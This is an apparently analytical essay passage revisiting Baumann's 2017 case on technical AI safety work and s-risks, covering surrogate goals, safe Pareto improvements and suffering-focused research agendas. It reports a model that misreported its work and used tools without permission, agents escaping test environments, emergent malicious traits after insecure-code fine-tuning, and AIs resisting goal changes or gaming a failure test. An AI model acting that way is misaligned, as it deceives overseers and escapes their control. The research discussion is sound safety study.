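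OpenAI went further with the next version, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than the one before it about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

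The episode fits Baumann's economic argument well. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because it was not reliable enough, which is what he expected companies to do. But customers might notice these faults, so the decision doesn't show that companies will pay to remove faults that stay hidden for years, which was Dai's concern. The model had also become worse in these respects while becoming more capable, so alignment can get worse even at a company with strong reasons to invest in it. Zeff also called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

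Regulation has so far done less than Baumann's argument requires. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Yet OpenAI was still proposing "a starting point" for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026.

Baumann was therefore right that large companies would take up safety as AI became more capable and its failures more damaging, though their investment is still much smaller than the response to climate change. He expected heavy investment because he expected a slow transition, in which companies and governments would have decades to respond. The investment has instead begun when many forecasters expect them to have only a few more years. Technical work in general is no longer as clearly neglected as it was in 2017, but others may not finish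 it in time.

### Whether uncertainty counts against technical work

Baumann's third variable is certainty about how AI will develop. Engineers need a reasonably good model of a machine to say what would make it safe, so the less people know about future AI, the harder it is to find technical measures that will work. For example, a method for inspecting an explicit utility function is useless if advanced AI has no such function. Baumann concedes that radical uncertainty affects every way of shaping AI and might even be a reason to work on something else entirely, but he thinks it hurts technical work more.

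He gives no further argument for this, but the claim is somewhat plausible. An international agreement that makes rival governments more willing to cooperate could help under almost any design of AI, and so could wider concern about suffering. But work on a particular algorithm may become worthless when the field adopts another. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made a related point about what they called nearsightedness, arguing that researchers would know much more about the threat during a slow takeoff, which could make their work several times more valuable than work done without that knowledge.

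The important difference, though, is how specific the work is, which varies within both categories. Methods for securing computers or testing whether a system deceives its users may be useful for many kinds of AI. A law that defines dangerous models by the amount of computing power used to train them could become obsolete as quickly as any algorithm. Even spreading good values relies on the forecast that human values will still have influence after advanced AI arrives. Technical research can also reduce uncertainty by showing how AI systems behave and which safety methods fail.

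Uncertainty also gives people a reason to keep their resources flexible if they will know more later. Baumann doesn't separate this effect from the previous one. Vinding therefore recommends building up the movement and saving money until altruists are better informed. This advice is good on long timelines but risky on short ones, because the better opportunity might come too late to use.

Technical work looks better on this variable than it did in 2017. Researchers can now observe and measure dishonesty and disregard for instructions in the AI agents of 2026, whereas nobody in 2017 could study a system much like them. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, it will probably have much in common with these agents. A later change of design could still make much of the research irrelevant, and a very fast takeoff would make such a change harder to foresee. This is another reason to discount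 the value of technical work in a very fast takeoff, the scenario where Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it would matter most.

### Baumann's recommendations

Baumann was mildly skeptical of technical work on control but considered it a viable option, partly because he might be wrong about AI and partly because technical researchers can persuade the wider AI community to take safety seriously.

Baumann wanted the effective altruism movement to pursue a variety of approaches. He thought the movement was neglecting non-technical work, and cited a guide to AI policy by the careers organization 80,000 Hours in support. If Longterm Wiki's figures are roughly right, that neglect is no longer obvious. There are now almost as many non-technical workers as technical ones, and their number has been growing faster, though the figures cover the whole field rather than effective altruists alone.

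He also recommended "meta" activities, meaning efforts to increase effective altruists' influence in the AI community by building expertise and credibility. He thought this was valuable whatever one believes about AI scenarios. Recent events support him to some extent. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within. Outsiders with the right skills can evidently gain access to a much larger company. But those skills are largely technical, so following his advice may lead people back to the kind of work he was skeptical about.

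Influence can also do harm. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it, causing the fast takeoff that the warnings were meant to prevent. Whether credibility in the AI community helps depends on how people use it, which in turn depends on the scenarios they expect.

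## What follows for preventing s-risks

Baumann's doubts about technical work concern research on the control problem. In the 2017 essay, he adds that the best work depends on a person's goals as well as their forecasts. His own main goal was to prevent s-risks, and he expected that "fewer people will work on the issues that matter most to me".

For someone with that goal, this makes his second variable much less important. Heavy investment by others makes an extra researcher less useful only if the others are working on the same problem. A company could spend billions on making its AI obedient without studying whether the AI might run simulations of minds that suffer, or how it would respond to an extortionist. A person could therefore accept Baumann's whole forecast, including a soft takeoff and plentiful safety funding, and still choose technical research aimed at s-risks. His third variable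 still matters, though, because safeguards against suffering are as hard to design for an unknown machine as any other safeguards.

### Worst-case AI safety

Baumann built on this point in a later post, *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. Worst-case AI safety is technical work on designing AI so that it reliably avoids s-risks, whether or not it shares human values. Such an AI would not create vast suffering to achieve its goals, and its conflicts with other AIs or with humans would not escalate into disaster. This second requirement means that nobody should have a reason to extort the AI by threatening to cause suffering, and that the AI should not make or carry out such threats itself. Gloor's fail-safe measures apply only if alignment fails, but worst-case AI safety also covers aligned AI, since even a perfectly aligned AI could be a target for extortion.

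Baumann defended the idea on three grounds that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes:

- Importance. This depends mainly on values. People who put preventing severe suffering first will favor worst-case safety, while people who place great value on a utopian future will tend to favor alignment.
- Tractability. Preventing particular bad outcomes is less ambitious than giving an AI the whole of human values, so it may be somewhat easier. Baumann conceded that the difference could be small if the main difficulty is getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behavior.
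- Neglectedness. Companies have a strong economic incentive to make AI do what its users want, but probably none to take precautions against s-risks. Baumann therefore expected alignment to attract many more people over time and worst-case safety to remain a minority interest.

The incentive argument works better for some s-risks than for others, a distinction Baumann does not make. No customer pays to protect simulated workers from pain, so companies would probably ignore the problem. But a bank whose AI controls large sums has an obvious commercial reason to protect the AI from extortion, and would fund research on threats if it thought they were likely.

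Baumann also wrote that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment research were also the best way to reduce s-risks. A reader replied that such coincidences are normal in computer science. For example, Google uses the same algorithms to answer very different queries, and a method for sorting numbers will also sort words.

Another commenter granted the point but doubted that the overlap would be complete. He argued that the very worst failures come from alignment that works in some respects and goes wrong in others, so they would not arise if nobody tried to align AI. His mention of ideas "I suggested" in *Suffering-focused AI safety* identifies him as Lukas Gloor.

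Baumann agreed that alignment techniques could in principle give an AI any goal, including preventing s-risks, but he expected people to use them for human values or profit. He was less sure that a completely misaligned AI would be comparatively harmless, since it might cause suffering incidentally or fight with aligned AIs. He also pointed out that people are already working on alignment, so even if near misses are the worst outcome, more work might make them either more or less likely. For anyone choosing a career, the relevant comparison is therefore between a little more alignment work and a little less, and extra work could turn a near miss into a success.

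### From backup goals to harmless targets

In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann collected possible safeguards, most of them other people's ideas, and warned that many or all might prove infeasible. One, from Caspar Oesterheld, who worked at the Foundational Research Institute in 2016, develops the backup goal that Gloor had suggested. An AI's designers write a test for whether its utility function, U₁, has failed. They then give the AI a single function that equals U₁ if the test finds no failure and a more cautious function, U₂, if it does. U₂ might make the AI risk-averse, so that it would rather compromise than fight.

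Combining both parts in one function is meant to keep the AI from resisting a change of goal. An AI that maximized only U₁ would have a reason to stop anyone from replacing its goal, whereas the combined function already includes that change. But the AI might still try to influence the test if it could score higher under one part than the other, and Baumann left open how to recognize failure.

Developers can't expect an unfinished AI to pursue human values if it escapes from a test environment. Baumann also suggested that, during testing, they give it a simple goal that would not lead to astronomical suffering if it escaped. Developers might also avoid tests in which the AI has to model other minds, since detailed models might suffer and would help the AI practice extortion. But a test has to be complex enough to reveal what the AI can do.

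OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, so escapes are no longer hypothetical. But the remedy of a simple temporary goal suits those agents poorly because they are language models. They learn to imitate people from human writing before anyone tests them, and they have no separate component where developers could set such a goal.

In the same comment, Gloor wrote that most of his own early ideas now seemed inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He disliked many of the ideas on Baumann's list for similar reasons, and preferred research on bargaining and threats, including what Baumann called surrogate goals.

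A surrogate goal gives threats a harmless target. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V is a heavy penalty if anyone makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out this threat, she isn't killed.

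Several things must go right for this to work:

- The new goal must not distort Alice's ordinary behavior, which is why Baumann chose an object that hardly ever exists.
- Bob must believe that she really cares about the sphere.
- He must have no reason to threaten her life as well. Baumann suggested making the penalty grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob could raise the stakes with a bigger one.
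- Threats should become neither more nor less attractive overall. If they became more attractive, extortionists would gain. If they became less attractive, extortionists might punish people for adopting surrogate goals, and the punishment would fall on what those people originally cared about.

The last condition is hard to meet because, as Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), the parties will usually not know exactly how attractive one threat is compared with another.

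Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried the idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that would cost the threatener the same amount. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, or to burn $100. They aimed to make the agent respond to both threats in the same way.

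Instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method worked much better, and about equally well. In the three-step method, the model first checked whether a scenario contained a harmless surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version. Each step ran in a separate context, and the last context left out the fact that the original threat was harmless, which might have made the model refuse more readily. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, because it left scenarios without surrogate threats unchanged.

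The experiment tested only how the threatened agent responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose the harmless threat. Since the agents were meant to care equally about both kinds of threat, a threatener would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making agents somewhat less willing to give in to ordinary threats, though this could change an agent's behavior in undesirable ways if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal.

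Still, the idea carried over from the abstract utility-maximizing agents of 2017 to language models, while the backup utility function requires a kind of design that today's agents don't have. Baumann's worry about uncertainty is therefore a much stronger objection to some technical proposals than to others, even within worst-case safety.

### Planning for aligned AI

Baumann's interest in threats fits the forecast in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, the 2018 post in which he gave narrow alignment a 90 percent chance, or 80 percent after weighing others' views. Baumann gave three reasons:

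1. AI may arrive gradually or in distributed form, and some kinds of advanced AI, such as brain emulations, might not raise the usual alignment problem at all.
2. People will invest heavily in alignment if they have to, and the investment should pay off. They can choose an AI's goals and internal structure, which an employer cannot do with an employee, and they need only one approach to work.
3. Even if the first two reasons fail, existing ideas look promising. A powerful learning system could learn what people approve of, much as it learns anything else. Its picture of human values would not have to be perfect for it to grasp that people dislike manipulation and want to be consulted.

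The AI researcher Adam Gleave agreed with the general argument, especially the second reason, but rejected the third. In Baumann's example, one system learns to score outcomes by how much people would approve of them, and another looks for ways to get a high score. Gleave pointed out that the second system is in effect an adversary of the first, because it will exploit any error in the scores. This is safe only if the scoring system is strong and the optimizer is weak, but any breakthrough that improved one would probably improve the other. With the methods of the time, an AI could get a very high learned score even when its true score was worse than random.

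Gleave still expected researchers to solve the problem through a concerted effort on alignment. But this makes the third reason depend on the second, and Baumann had offered the third in case the second failed. Wei Dai raised the related concern that people learned to tell help from manipulation by dealing with other people, so their judgment may fail when an AI is doing the persuading. Baumann replied that his intuition was still that the distinction has a fairly simple core, but he was not sure how to put it into words.

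Baumann accepted that most people might reasonably work on alignment as a precaution, even if alignment will probably succeed. He thought this reasoning did not hold for someone trying to prevent s-risks, because aligned AI could also cause them, and it was not obvious to him that alignment would reduce expected suffering. The post therefore ends by advising suffering reducers to assume that narrow alignment will succeed and to look for ways to prevent s-risks in that case.

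How good this advice is depends on three quantities: the probability *p* of narrow alignment, the suffering *A* that a year of work could prevent if AI is aligned, and the suffering *M* that a year of different work could prevent if it is not. Planning for aligned AI is better if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*. At Baumann's 90 percent, *M* would have to be more than nine times *A* to reverse the advice. At 80 percent, it would have to be more than four times *A*, and at 50 percent, it would only have to be greater than *A*. Baumann assumes in a footnote that there is no extreme difference in how easily people can influence the two cases. But the comparison depends just as much on how severe the suffering would be in each case, and a factor of four is not extreme for quantities this uncertain.

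He was also unsure of the 80 percent. He told Dai that it reflected his impressions of effective altruists he had talked to, who were not a representative group. He did not take narrow alignment to mean that all would go well, either. Counting failures of cooperation, drifting values and destructive economic competition, he put the chance of something going wrong at well over 10 percent, and "plausibly more than 50%".

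The advice leaves open the 2017 choice between technical and non-technical work. If AI will do what people want, it becomes more important that people want the right things, which supports moral advocacy and better policy. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) develops this concern, arguing that aligning AI with society's current, flawed values could lock in those flaws. Technical work also remains useful, including surrogate goals and research on how AIs should make decisions.

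### One AI or many

In his exchange with Dai, Baumann wrote that from a suffering-focused perspective, a distributed rise of AI seemed worse than a single system quickly taking over. He reasoned that a singleton, which has no rivals to exchange threats with, is less likely to end up in conflict.

In the 2017 essay, Baumann saw his expectation of distributed AI as a reason to be skeptical of technical work, since there would be no single agent to control. If distributed AI also means more threats and wars between powerful systems, the same expectation is a reason to study how those systems bargain. Much of that study is technical, and it does not require anyone to control the whole economy.

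*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) takes a wider view that partly supports Baumann. Sotala and Gloor argue that without a singleton, competition might force everyone to give up things they value. They cite Bostrom's example of a world of uploaded minds that work constantly. If anxious or unhappy minds were the most productive, competition could fill the world with them even though nobody wanted that. Better technology would also give more power to people who enjoy cruelty. A superintelligent singleton with suitable values could prevent all this.

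But a singleton with the wrong values could cause suffering on the same scale, for instance through the robot workers in Gloor's 2016 report. Pain might be an efficient way of guiding such workers, and an AI with no equals to cooperate with might have no use for empathy. Even an AI with good intentions might cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that wants to maximize happiness and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second's delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If designing painless robots would take longer, it might send out ones that suffer.

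Baumann's comparison is therefore incomplete. A singleton removes the danger of conflict between AIs, but it also leaves no one able to restrain it. Whether a singleton would lead to more suffering than multiple competing AIs depends largely on the singleton's goals, so the control problem is relevant here too.

### The two centers' current work

The Center on Long-Term Risk has chosen mostly technical work. In its *2025 Plans*, published in February 2025, Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook set out to gain expertise and build relationships with AI companies and the wider safety community. This resembles what Baumann called "meta" activity in 2017, though they pursued it through experiments on language models.

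Those experiments became one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main research agendas. It deals with personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a model. Niels Warncke explains in the *Model Persona Research Agenda* that no single path to catastrophe stands out, so the center wants research whose findings would be useful in many scenarios. Baumann thought uncertainty counted against technical work, but Warncke treats it as a reason to choose technical work that depends less on any one forecast.

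The main concern is that AI might acquire traits such as spite or sadism. In one experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and it also began giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. A malicious AI would be misaligned, so this agenda covers the case that Baumann advised suffering reducers to set aside. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on this result. Companies evidently have reasons to study some s-risk precautions after all, at least where the danger would also make their products worse.

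The other agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, a broader class of methods that includes surrogate goals. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes these as changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two AIs could bargain as they would have otherwise but agree that, if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

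DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt such methods by default, but he worries that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal to limit later conflicts. He plans to test whether current models recommend rash, irreversible commitments, and to persuade AI companies to keep these options open where doing so takes little effort.

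The center also works on "strategic readiness", which means finding out when and how an intervention would robustly reduce s-risks. It tries to identify ways its own projects could backfire, and says that some efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. Whereas Baumann asked in 2017 which work is best under a given forecast, the center is asking which work would still help if the forecast were wrong, and when to begin it.

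The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, leans more toward non-technical work. Its *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* weighs AI's enormous potential effects against doubts about whether a small group can steer them, and recommends taking AI seriously without letting it crowd out everything else. The center favors building a field of suffering-focused AI governance, which it thinks could be useful in many futures, and researching neglected subjects, including worst-case AI safety.

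The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes that governance explicitly consider suffering, including that of animals and possible artificial minds. The center expects to support many familiar measures, such as better testing of AI systems and international cooperation, but would judge each one by its effect on suffering. Together, the two centers cover both sides of Baumann's 2017 choice, and neither treats the other side as a mistake.

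There is little evidence that the essay influenced any of this. The forum copy received a score of 7 and four comments, which were about programming or takeoff, not s-risks. Baumann's post on surrogate goals has had a clearer effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the post with coining the term but traces the idea to Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work. Oesterheld and colleagues also cite the post as a source for their experiments.
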